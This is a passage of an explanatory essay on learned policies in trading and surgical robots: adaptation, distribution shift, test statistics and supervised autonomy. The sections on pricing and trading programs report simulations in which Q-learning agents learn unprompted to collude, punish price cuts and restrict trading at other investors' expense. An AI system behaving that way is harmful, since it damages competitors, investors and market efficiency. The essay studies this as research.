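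One objection is that people already framed the problem through the training data and the reward. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) treats deciding which problems are worthwhile as a value judgement, and finds it largely absent in AI systems because whoever writes the prompt or sets the goal makes that judgement. It argues that even systems that automate research rank hypotheses within a goal that someone gave them. Ferreira adds that the people who build a learned system choose its data, the criteria it pursues and its role, and that others can hold them to account for those choices.

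This objection applies well to the camera robot. Its software grouped events in videos of 109 gallbladder removals and found 12 recurring ways of handling the camera, such as a controlled approach or a withdrawal when the lens is dirty. Nobody wrote these strategies down beforehand, but Zhou and colleagues chose the three kinds of event (instruments working on tissue, changes of distance, and loss of a clear view) and the measurements that described each event. They also settled on 12 groups after trying numbers from 8 to 16.

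*From Formulation to Articulation*, a 2026 proposal, sets an even higher standard. It grades AI's role in formulating research problems in information theory. At the lowest grade, people supply the problem and the system looks for a solution. At the middle grade, people supply a broad aim and the system proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the work. At the top grade, the system has only general guidance about the field and must identify a question and explain why it matters before anyone selects it. A close variant of a problem supplied by a person doesn't count. On this scale, an execution algorithm given an order to fill is at the lowest grade, however it learned to trade. A robot that invents its own sub-goals might reach the middle grade.

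The objection is right that the frame came from things people did, but that doesn't mean people hold it. To hold a frame, a person must at least be able to state it and change it. Nobody at the fund can do that for the weight of 0.5, because nobody knows it exists. The traders produced the records while filling orders, not knowing that they were setting a policy for later ones, and the engineers may have used those records simply because they had them.

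Even a deliberately framed problem can be loosely defined. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) points out that a single business aim, such as losing fewer customers, can be formulated as several different machine-learning problems, and that practitioners choose among them using their own expertise, with little systematic guidance. The person who sets a system's goal may therefore have decided less than the objection assumes.

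But even if no person holds the frame, it doesn't follow that the system does. The trading network can't state or reconsider the weight it puts on risk either. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* suggests testing a system by giving it a badly specified problem and seeing whether it points out the fault, considers other framings and holds off on answering, or gives a confident answer anyway. For example, an order to sell 100,000 shares of a company by tonight is badly specified if only 5,000 trade a day. A good trader would call the portfolio manager. A trading agent built on a language model could at least object in words, but a policy whose only outputs are order sizes has to pick a size.

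For policies of that kind, both sides of the dispute seem to be partly wrong. Training leaves the policy with a frame that nobody controls. People can regain control by finding out what the frame is and reviewing it, as Zhou and colleagues partly did. Three surgeons sorted 30 clips from each of the 12 groups into categories of camera handling. The groups had a purity of 0.81, so about four in five clips belonged to the most common category in their group. These were the most typical clips of each group, so agreement on borderline cases was probably lower. A surgeon can also recognise a strategy without approving of it. The fund could do something similar by telling the portfolio manager that its network behaves as if k were 0.5 and asking whether she wants that.

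### Following guidance without its reasons

A person may still benefit from guidance whose reasoning they can't reproduce. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, in which someone or something else does the reasoning and the person acts on the result. Ferreira distinguishes "knowing conformity", where people understand why the guidance is right, from "mere conformity", where they only know how to follow it. A child who avoids the stove because a parent said so shows mere conformity, but avoids the burn just as well as a child who knows that the stove burns. A bank manager who relies on a learned program to sort loan applications also shows mere conformity, as do most patients who follow a doctor's advice.

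Ferreira accepts that understanding is better, but argues that people who insisted on it would achieve only what each could work out alone. This argument is persuasive for much of surgery and trading. The portfolio manager doesn't have to derive 2x₁ = 4x₂ to benefit from the schedule, and a surgeon can use a steady camera without knowing how the network recognises smoke.

Ferreira discusses a drawback at length. People who don't know why guidance is right have trouble extending it to new cases, and people who are mistaken about why do even worse. A trader who has seen a program split three orders evenly might conclude that it always does, and plan for an even split on a day when it sells two-thirds in the morning.

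Ferreira's defence also depends on the claim that following a bad process is generally no more harmful than having no process, because either could turn out badly. This is hard to accept in an operating room. A robot that stops and a robot that cuts the wrong duct both fail to finish the operation, but the patient is far better off with the one that stops.

The argument also assumes that the process serves a worthwhile end, and Ferreira thinks people can judge an inscrutable process only by its outcomes. To do that, they have to know which outcomes matter. The manager can leave the algebra to the program, but if she also lets it choose between low impact, low risk and matching the market, she cannot tell whether it is working.

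Even when the goal is settled, a fault can take a long time to show up in the outcomes. Suppose the fund wants the lowest impact cost, but the program follows market volume instead, which costs an extra $800 per order. If the shares trade at $50 and typically move by 0.5% between morning and afternoon, the value of 50,000 unsold shares changes by about $12,500 for reasons unrelated to the program. The fund would need about (2 × 12,500 ÷ 800)² orders, or nearly a thousand, for $800 to be twice the standard error. The manager could have found the mistake by reading the objective if someone had written it down.

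## When the system adapts its own behaviour

A thousand orders will expose an $800 fault only if the same program handles all of them. If the fund's engineers retrain the network after every hundred orders, the manager never has enough results from any one version to judge it. A program that merely slows down when buyers are scarce doesn't cause this problem, although people might call both programs adaptive.

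### Four kinds of adaptation

A fixed policy π can react to what it observes while π stays the same. The one-line selling rule sells faster when it has fallen behind, and a locked suturing policy moves the needle left when the wound edge slides left. Anyone with the program and a record of its inputs can rerun it and get the same actions.

A policy can also use the recent past within one session, such as an operation or a trading day:

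action = π(observation, h), followed by h ← f(h, observation)

Here h is the internal state, a set of stored numbers that the system updates as it works and clears at the end of the session. Suppose a suturing robot measures unusually high resistance on its first three stitches. Its internal state then reflects stiff tissue, and the robot pulls harder on the fourth. The same camera image would have led to a gentler pull at the start of the operation, so the robot will seem inconsistent to an investigator who has only the image. The investigator needs the record of the first three stitches to reproduce the fourth.

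When engineers retrain a system, they change its parameters between versions, usually with new data and away from the patient or the market. The maker knows when version 2 replaced version 1, but a surgeon or trader may not know unless the maker announces it. Even the maker may have only a rough idea of how the system's behaviour changed.

Continuous learning changes the parameters while the system is in use:

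θ ← θ + a correction based on the latest result

If a surgical robot keeps learning while it sutures, the policy that ties the tenth knot differs slightly from the one that tied the ninth. Unless the system stores a copy of its parameters at every step, nobody can tell afterwards which policy tied a given knot.

| Adaptation | What changes | How fast | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting | The action | At every step | Anyone with the program and its inputs |
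| Using the recent past | The internal state | At every step, until the session ends | Anyone who also has the record of the session |
| Retraining | The parameters | Between versions, perhaps weeks or months apart | The maker, and users if the maker tells them |
| Continuous learning | The parameters | During use, possibly after every action | Possibly nobody, without stored copies |

The boundaries between these kinds of adaptation are not very firm. The internal state and the parameters are both stored numbers, and retraining a fund's network every night is close to continuous learning. Anyone supervising the system mainly needs to know whether a change outlasts the session and whether someone tests the changed policy before the system uses it.

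Watching the system from outside may not answer either question. *Deep Learning can Replicate Adaptive Traders in a Limit-Order-Book Financial Market* (le Calvez and Cliff, 2018) describes a neural network trained in a simulated market to copy ZIP, a 1990s program that learns from its own experience as it trades. IBM researchers found in 2001 that ZIP outperformed human traders in laboratory markets. The network was given only ZIP's quotes, the client orders ZIP was working on and the public list of bids and offers. It was feed-forward, so it had no internal state to carry information from one input to the next. It still reproduced ZIP's adaptive trading and made more profit than ZIP. The simulation was simple and the copied trader was a program rather than a person, but the experiment shows that a policy that only reacts can look very much like one that learns.

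### Which kinds are in use

Robots that operate on patients mostly seem to react within a plan that a surgeon has approved. The AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a treatment plan that the surgeon defines. Shahid and colleagues found no reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living person, so none of the policies they reviewed can have been learning while operating autonomously on patients. Most of these policies perform a single skill on one fixed set-up and work poorly with other instruments, procedures and anatomy. A maker would probably have to retrain a policy to extend it.

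There is less evidence about software already in hospitals. Even when an FDA submission describes the use of machine learning, it doesn't show how often the maker has retrained the model since. It is also hard to count the systems that use recent input. A network that recognises the phase of an operation may well need the preceding minutes of video, because two phases can look alike in a single image, but its user sees only the label.

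*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, that trading platforms had begun to deploy reinforcement-learning programs, and that leading hedge funds were increasingly adopting AI. The paper's introduction describes the reinforcement-learning programs as adapting in real time. But the paper later calls real-time training impractical because exploration costs money, learning is slow, real data are scarce and expensive, and several programs learning at once are not guaranteed to converge. It says hedge funds often train execution strategies in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

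The later passage is more convincing, because a fund has little reason to pay for random experiments with its clients' orders. So the usual arrangement in 2025 and 2026 was probably a policy trained in advance and retrained occasionally, with small quantities such as a volatility estimate updated during the day. This is an inference, since trading firms rarely publish what they run, and regulatory approval of an order type doesn't by itself show whether the program learns from each trade.

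Van Lier and colleagues argue that robots that keep acquiring skills on their own would be most valuable where nobody can specify the task or the surroundings in advance. They also point out that even if a robot's intended purpose limits where it works, designers can't fully foresee what it will learn, so it is hard to identify the risks and design safeguards. This is a serious objection in surgery, where a robot might find out that a technique is bad by using it on a patient.

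### Distribution shift and feedback

Even a locked system can get worse, through distribution shift. This means that the conditions in use differ from those in training. If P(c) is how often a condition c occurs and f(c) is how often the policy fails under it, then

overall failure rate = Σ P(c) × f(c)

Suppose a suturing policy fails on 1% of stitches in ordinary tissue and 20% in scarred tissue. If 2% of the tissue in training and testing was scarred, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. A hospital that does many repeat operations might have scarring in 30% of its cases. The same policy would fail on 6.7% of stitches there, almost five times as many, although no parameter has changed.

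The hospital could have predicted this if the maker had published separate failure rates for ordinary and scarred tissue. Nobody can make such a prediction for a condition that never came up in testing, because its failure rate, f(c), is unknown. Engineers can simulate unusual conditions, but van Lier and colleagues caution that people don't know how probable the simulated scenarios are, so P(c) is also unknown.

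A policy that moves from a simulator to a physical robot faces distribution shift immediately. Shahid and colleagues sometimes found a large gap in success rates, but mean position errors never differed by more than 0.61 mm. Even a small difference in position can matter if it decides whether a gripper catches the tissue. Engineers commonly respond with domain randomization, varying the simulator's lighting, textures or tissue stiffness during training in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range.

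Feedback occurs when the system's own actions change the data it learns from. Suppose a learned execution algorithm sells mostly in the morning. Its sales push morning prices down, so morning looks like a bad time to sell in its records. The fund retrains it on those records, and the new version sells in the afternoon, which makes the afternoon look bad in the next set. Both sets of records are accurate, but each partly reflects the effects of the version that produced it.

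In surgery, feedback could arise from the surgeon's takeovers. If she takes over whenever the tissue is scarred, the recordings of the robot's own work will contain mostly easy stitches. A maker that retrains on those recordings alone will produce a policy with even less experience of scarring and little experience of recovering from errors. Keeping the surgeon's takeovers in the training data would help, because they show what a skilled person did in situations the robot couldn't handle.

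### Why a test result belongs to one version

A run of 300 test stitches without a failure suggests a failure rate below 1%, but only for the parameters tested. Suppose the maker retrains the policy, and the new version acts as the old one did on 99% of stitches. The old test provides no evidence about how the new version performs on the other 1%. If it failed on all of those, its failure rate could be close to 2%.

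Engineers can look for differences by running the old and new versions on the same stored images. This takes little effort and catches many unintended changes. But the recording shows only what happened after the old version's movement, so engineers can see where the versions differ but can't tell whether the new movement works. If the policy has an internal state, they have to replay the images in order, because the action depends on what came before.

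With continuous learning, 300 successful stitches come from 300 slightly different policies, and the policy that will make stitch 301 has no results of its own. If the parameters have barely changed, the earlier successes are still some evidence of how the new policy will perform. However, where two actions score almost equally, a tiny change in the parameters can switch the policy from one to the other. The safest arrangement is to collect data from the system, train a new version separately, and test it before release. This turns continuous learning into retraining, which the rules on changing approved medical devices also favour.

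### Learning among other learners

Trading programs can disrupt one another even if they don't learn, as they did in the US flash crash of 2010. If they do learn, each operates among others that are also changing, so distribution shift and feedback occur together. Economists have studied this mostly with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for every combination of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program updates the entry it has just used:

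Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward the program received, s′ is the state it reached, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for any action a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new result, and γ is the value of a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the entry is 100, the reward is 8, the highest entry in the next state is also 100, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The bracket is 8 + 95 = 103, and the entry rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 103 = 100.3.

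The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to test its effect. In these experiments, random picks become rarer over time. A single program learning in stable surroundings will find the best policy if certain mathematical conditions hold. There is no such general guarantee when several programs learn together, because each one's changes alter the rewards the others receive.

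### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state was the two prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs knew nothing about the market in advance, could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration.

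They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the experiment's demand formula, monopoly profit is about 50% higher than competitive profit, so a gain of 0.85 means earning over 40% more than under full competition.

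High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two programs that had learned badly might also charge too much, so Calvano and colleagues looked for a scheme of reward and punishment. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and their gains nearly vanished. The gains also shrank when the programs gave little weight to the future. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.35, the gain was only 0.16, and rounding to the 15 permitted prices could account for most of that. For one typical pair of settings, both programs played a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average they lost only 0.2% of the payoff they could have had. Collusion weakened as the researchers added competitors, but remained substantial with three or four.

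### Two routes to collusion in trading

Coordination is harder in a financial market, because traders see prices but not one another's orders. Dou and colleagues still found a similar result. In their main simulations, two Q-learning speculators receive an asset's true value as input and choose how much to trade. Other traders buy or sell at random, which adds noise. A third group ignores news about the asset and buys more when its price is low. A market maker sets the price from total order flow and past data. Every period brings a new asset, comparable to an option about to expire.

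A simplified example without noise shows what the speculators can gain by holding back. Suppose the asset is worth $6 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares the speculators buy raise the price by 50 cents.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $4.00 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $3.00 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $3.75 | $10,125 | $6,750 |

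Buying 4,000 each is the competitive outcome, since neither can earn more by changing only its own purchase. Both earn more if they buy 3,000 each, but either could then earn still more by buying 4,500 at the other's expense. In this example perfect collusion adds only 12.5% to profits, much less than in the pricing experiment. That fits the paper's main low-noise case, in which Δ was about 0.75 but profits were only about 10% above the competitive level.

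Dou and colleagues describe two ways the programs come to restrain their trading. One depends on price triggers and appeared when noise was low and many investors ignored news. Under these conditions, the last price is a fairly good indicator of whether everyone placed small orders. Early in training, large orders look best because the opponent is acting at random. Once both programs favour large orders, they reduce each other's profits and the Q-values of those orders fall. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders keep price moves moderate, so the pattern reinforces itself. After a big price move, large orders still have the higher Q-value, and both programs switch to them. This switch works as a punishment, although neither program represents cheating.

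To test this explanation, the researchers added unexpected noise orders once the programs had settled. An extra order worth 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade did not change what the programs did next. Extra orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similar bursts of aggressive trading in the following period, as a trigger should. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' state, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to enforce restraint on each other.

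The other route, which the paper calls over-pruning, appeared when noise was high or few investors ignored news. It results from feedback in how the program learns. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one 9, the table has both values right, α is 0.1, and future rewards don't count. If random traders push the price against the large order and it loses 30, its entry drops to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The program now picks small orders, so it rarely gets a result that could correct the 6. If the large order instead gets lucky by the same amount and earns 50, its entry rises to 14. The program then keeps sending large orders, and ordinary results bring the entry back towards 10. Bad luck therefore distorts the table for longer than good luck does, and luck of either kind affects large orders more.

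Both programs come to trade too cautiously, so both earn more than they would under competition. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a period, it profited at the other's expense, and the other didn't react. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger route collusion by "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning route collusion by "artificial stupidity". Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the low-noise case, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, almost entirely from the investors who ignored news.

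### How far the results carry over

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, and the other investors would lose just as much whatever that behaviour was called.

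Over-pruning is a more doubtful example of collusion. Calvano and colleagues would probably not count it, because nothing deters a trader from deviating. They discuss earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which programs without memory kept prices even higher than programs with memory, which looks like a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues also expect firms to discard programs that optimise badly. In the example above, a fund would earn 12.5% more by trading 4,500 shares than by staying at 3,000, so its engineers would have good reason to look for that opportunity. But over-pruning arises where noise is high, and noise might hide the opportunity for a long time.

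Training time is a further difficulty, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge. With mid-range settings, their pricing programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. The trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second of the trading day, that is between three and a half years and more than 8,000 years, so programs that learned only from live trading would almost certainly never settle.

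Simulation removes much of this difficulty, because Dou and colleagues could run all 1,000 sessions of an experiment in six hours or less on 400 processor cores. However, their two programs trained together, whereas rival funds train separately, each against its own model of the market. A program that has learned to punish one particular opponent may not coordinate with one it has not trained with. Coordination therefore depends largely on how similar the funds' programs are. The pricing result held when the firms had different costs and demand, and Dou and colleagues also ran speculators with different learning rates. Two real funds might differ much more, because they can buy different data, allow different actions and use different learning methods. But funds that bought their software from the same supplier could be more alike than they realise.

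Evidence from real markets is thin. Dou and colleagues cite work by Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), who found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price patterns. The same kind of investor loses in the simulations, but a single program with no rival to coordinate with could profit in the same way. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess. In the simulations, researchers could identify the mechanism by forcing one program to trade more and recording how the other responded. A regulator can't do that in a live market, and would have to find a naturally occurring deviation large enough to stand out from other orders.

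## How the surgeon's role changes

Surgical researchers can experiment more freely than market regulators because they can test a robot on silicone, organs from dead animals or anaesthetised pigs long before anyone considers using it on a patient. Few hospital robots use a learned policy, so these tests are the best evidence of which parts of an operation such a policy could take over from a surgeon.

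| Test | Who framed the task | Who chose the next step | Who carried it out | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots removing gallbladders from live pigs (2026) | Surgeons | Surgeons | Surgeons, through the robots | Surgeons |
| STAR joining bowel in live pigs (2022) | Surgeons and engineers | An operator, from plans that software generated | The robot | The operator |
| SRT-H clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders outside the body (2025) | Researchers | A learned policy | Another learned policy | A supervising person |
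| Appendectomy on live rabbits (2026) | Surgeon and engineers | The surgeon chose the phase, and a learned policy chose the movements | The learned policy | The surgeon |
| Holding the thread while a surgeon sews silicone (2026) | Researchers | The surgeon | The surgeon sewed, and a learned policy handled the thread | The surgeon |

A learned policy chose each step in only one test, which used a gallbladder already removed from the pig. In the tests on living animals, a person still made at least part of that choice.

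### Teleoperation and the humanoid robots

A teleoperated robot leaves every part of the decision with the surgeon. This is level 0, where *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still places most commercial systems. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, cite about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025. However, in a US sample from 2012 to 2019, surgeons used hand-held instruments for 75.8% of minimally invasive abdominal operations.

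In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that they had used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. Some coverage made it sound as if the robots had operated by themselves. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) described one operation as "led by a humanoid robot and assisted by a surgeon", although its photo captions said surgeons guided the robots. The headline of Cockerill's *World First* (2026) mentioned only the robots, but the summary below it described them as "operated by surgeons".

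Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots' every movement from a console, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* and the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) also describe the robots as teleoperated. The word "humanoid" describes a robot's shape, not who makes the decisions.

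According to The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First*, the surgeon used hand controllers, a stereo headset and a foot pedal. A human assistant helped in one operation, and in the other a second robot briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside. Each robot was about 5 feet tall and weighed about 60 pounds, while some conventional systems weigh 1,800. The robots gripped ordinary laparoscopic instruments through adapters, so they fit into the space where a human assistant would stand.

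The trade-off was worse control for the surgeons. In laboratory tests, the robots did better than manual laparoscopy at moving pegs but were slower and less accurate than a da Vinci Xi. On average, the robots strayed 1.30 mm from a straight line and 10.40 mm from a circle. During the operations, the surgeons had to work with delays and weak robot arms, and the team repeatedly stopped to recalibrate. The surgeon's role had hardly shrunk, and the team had the extra work of keeping the robots running.

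Teleoperation is useful for training robots mainly because it records how the surgeon moved each instrument, whereas hand-held surgery normally produces only the camera video.

### STAR and the approved plan

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, does the surgeon's sewing. In 2022, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues reported using it to join two ends of small bowel in living pigs. This is difficult because bowel is soft and moves, and badly spaced stitches can leak. The software generated stitching plans, the operator selected one, and the robot sewed under supervision.

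STAR did not use a learned policy for stitching. Yee and colleagues attribute its results to engineered planners and markers on the tissue. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* contrasts STAR with a later robot that needed no near-infrared markers, 3D scanners or special fixtures. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes STAR's surgical plan as rigid and predetermined. "Rigid" is probably too strong, since tracking markers is meant to let the robot adjust when the tissue moves.

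The written plan gave the surgeon a specific proposal to approve. She can look at the proposed stitches on an image of the bowel and object that two are too far apart before the robot starts sewing. Her role shifts from sewing to reviewing the plan and then watching the robot carry it out. She can review the plan at her own pace, but she has to keep up with the robot while it sews.

The gastrointestinal review concludes from early bowel-joining tests that a supervised robot can match or surpass experts in precision and consistency. It suggests that the question is now where autonomy is safely useful, not whether it is. This seems premature where patients are concerned. Evenly spaced stitches are a reasonable sign of good work, but *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no study of how full or partial autonomy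 affected patient outcomes.

### SRT-H and its two layers

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, takes over choosing the next step as well as carrying it out. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, built it from two learned policies, one that plans in language and one that moves the instruments:

instruction = π_high(images)

movement = π_low(images, instruction)

According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy produces three outputs: a task instruction for the current step, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. When the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the correction instead of the task instruction. In one recorded run, the clip applier moved toward both of the gallbladder's tubes at once, and the high-level policy issued a correction so that the applier clipped only one.

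To collect training data for these corrections, Kim and colleagues had people deliberately place the robot in bad positions, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrate the recovery, which ordinary recordings don't show. They stored the recoveries separately from the ordinary demonstrations and trained with the flag on for one set and off for the other. The project page gives a total of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders.

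The researchers then ran the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training, and it completed the task on all eight without human intervention. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that the robot completed all 17 steps each time "without error", but also that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The robot therefore made nearly 50 errors across the eight runs and recovered from each one.

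The robot also performed only part of an operation. Its 17 steps covered the clipping and cutting, in which it grips the gallbladder, closes off the tubes and cuts them. The test didn't include deciding whether a patient needed surgery, getting in through the abdominal wall or stopping a living artery from bleeding. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but unlike blood from a cut artery, the dye doesn't keep flowing until someone stops it.

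Axel Krieger, one of the paper's authors, told Science Friday that the surgeon would be a supervisor who "could always stop and take over". The surgeon could also tell the robot aloud to grab the head of the gallbladder or move an arm to the left. Language helps because the surgeon and the high-level policy can give the low-level policy the same kinds of command. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* claims that language also makes the robot's decisions interpretable, which is only partly true. The surgeon can read which instruction the high-level policy issued, but not why, and the instruction doesn't specify the exact path of the clip applier.

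The supervisor of SRT-H has a harder job than the operator of STAR in one respect, because she has no plan to check beforehand. The high-level policy issues instructions during the operation. When the clip applier reaches for both tubes, she has to decide quickly whether to stop it or trust the robot to correct itself. Waiting may mean she stops it too late, but always stopping it would prevent many corrections that would have worked.

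### What eight successes out of eight can show

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of operations, and that one operation's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the usual one-sided 95% level, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that failed in 31% of operations would complete eight in a row without a failure about 5% of the time, compared with 43% for a robot that failed in 10%.

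Counting steps instead of gallbladders doesn't show that the robot is any more reliable. Eight runs of 17 steps make 136 successful steps, which puts the failure rate per step below about 2.2% if the steps are independent. But the robot has to complete all 17, and a 2.2% chance of failure at each step means about a 31% chance of failure over the whole procedure. According to the project page, the probability of failure grows with the length of a procedure. Even at 99% reliability per step, the robot would finish all 17 steps only 84% of the time.

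Even about 300 successes in a row, which would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%, might not be enough. Surgeons in the US remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean 7,000 failed operations a year. How bad that is depends on how the robot fails. It might freeze and leave the surgeon to finish, or it might cut the bile duct. A run without failures provides no direct evidence about which is more likely, although the recoveries show that at least some mistakes are reversible.

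The 31% also applies only to gallbladders like those eight, which were outside the body. The failure rate could be much higher in a living patient with heavy scarring.

The result is still impressive, because a robot that usually failed would be very unlikely to complete eight long procedures in a row without help. The eight successes show that the method can work, but not that it works reliably enough for a surgeon to leave the room.

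### The rabbit appendectomy

In 2026, Yee and colleagues moved a learned policy to surgery on living animals and let it cut with electricity. They collected the training data with small sensors attached to ordinary hand-held instruments, instead of recording a surgeon at a robot's console. The sensors measured each instrument's rotation, tilt and depth, and how far its jaws were open.

A surgeon used these instruments to remove the appendixes of four live rabbits. Each appendix could be cut off only once, so the surgeon rehearsed many times, pressing the foot pedal with the current off. The surgeon then cut with the current on in one final attempt per animal. The team recorded 1,003 attempts and kept 849, totaling 135 minutes, after removing faulty and irrelevant recordings. The policy therefore had at most four examples of a cut with the current on.

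#### Choosing the phase

The policy took in only 0.2 seconds of history, which is too little to tell whether it should be lifting the appendix or cutting it. It therefore also needed the current phase as an input: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut or cutting. The engineers had trained a separate network to recognise the phase from video. In tests on a dead rabbit, this network typically jumped to the last phase within about 10 seconds.

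In the live operations, the surgeon therefore selected the phase by pressing a key. The network's predictions matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases. Yee and colleagues suggest that the camera used in the live operations produced images too different from those in training.

The surgeon gave up nearly all of the handwork but still indicated the phase with a keypress, and the rest of the operation depended on that judgement. In simulation, the policy completed its approach and closed the jaws on tissue in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, and in 25% when the phase came from a network trained on the demonstration videos.

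#### Five conditions for the current

Electrosurgery uses an electric current to cut tissue and seal it. The policy could request the current, but the request had to pass five conditions before any flowed:

- The policy's output for the current had to exceed a threshold.
- The policy had to make the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
- The system had to be in an armed state.
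- An interlock under the operator's control had to allow it.

These hand-written limits reduce the chance that a single stray output will cause a burn, and they let a person block the current. But the jaw condition checks only that the jaws are closed, not what is between them. If they had closed on bowel instead of the appendix, a person watching the camera would have had to notice the mistake.

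#### The results in four animals

Yee and colleagues operated on four more rabbits in a single day. In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position against the demonstrations and handed control to the policy, but could take it back at any moment. The policy completed three of the four appendectomies, from the first grasp to the final cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. It completed two of these even though some measurements of the starting position were outside the range of the demonstrations.

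In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started from an awkward posture, and a safety program that monitors the joints stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up, and the team found no obvious abnormality.

The policy was gentle on the abdominal wall, according to the study's only measure of force there. Keyhole instruments pivot where they enter the body, and drifting away from that point strains the tissue. The drift never exceeded 0.84 mm under the policy, against a limit of 5 mm. Every reading above the limit that day came while a person was teleoperating the arms. This doesn't show that the policy was safer than a person, because people may have been making different and larger movements.

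One failure in four is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 75%. Excluding the fourth rabbit, because the policy never moved, gives three successes in three and lowers that limit to 63%. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was small and don't claim full autonomy. The experiment's main value is in showing that a policy trained on hand-held surgery can carry out the central part of an operation in a living animal.

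#### Why copying surgeons closely was not enough

Before the live operations, the team compared 31 designs in a simulator, running each 16 times. They also calculated each design's offline error, the average difference between the policy's movements and the surgeon's on stored recordings. Offline error turned out to be a bad way to pick the best policy, even though it is close to what imitation learning is designed to minimise.

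In the clearest case, the engineers used a network that had already learned to process images. They could leave it unchanged or let training on the surgical recordings change its last one to four layers, which they call blocks.

| Blocks that training could change | Offline error | Runs with an unsafe movement | Runs that completed the approach safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
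| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

A movement counted as unsafe if the instrument drifted more than 10 mm from its entry point, for example because the policy pushed hard against tissue. As the policies scored better at copying the surgeon, they made unsafe movements more often in the simulator. Each percentage comes from only 16 runs, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 6% to 69% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

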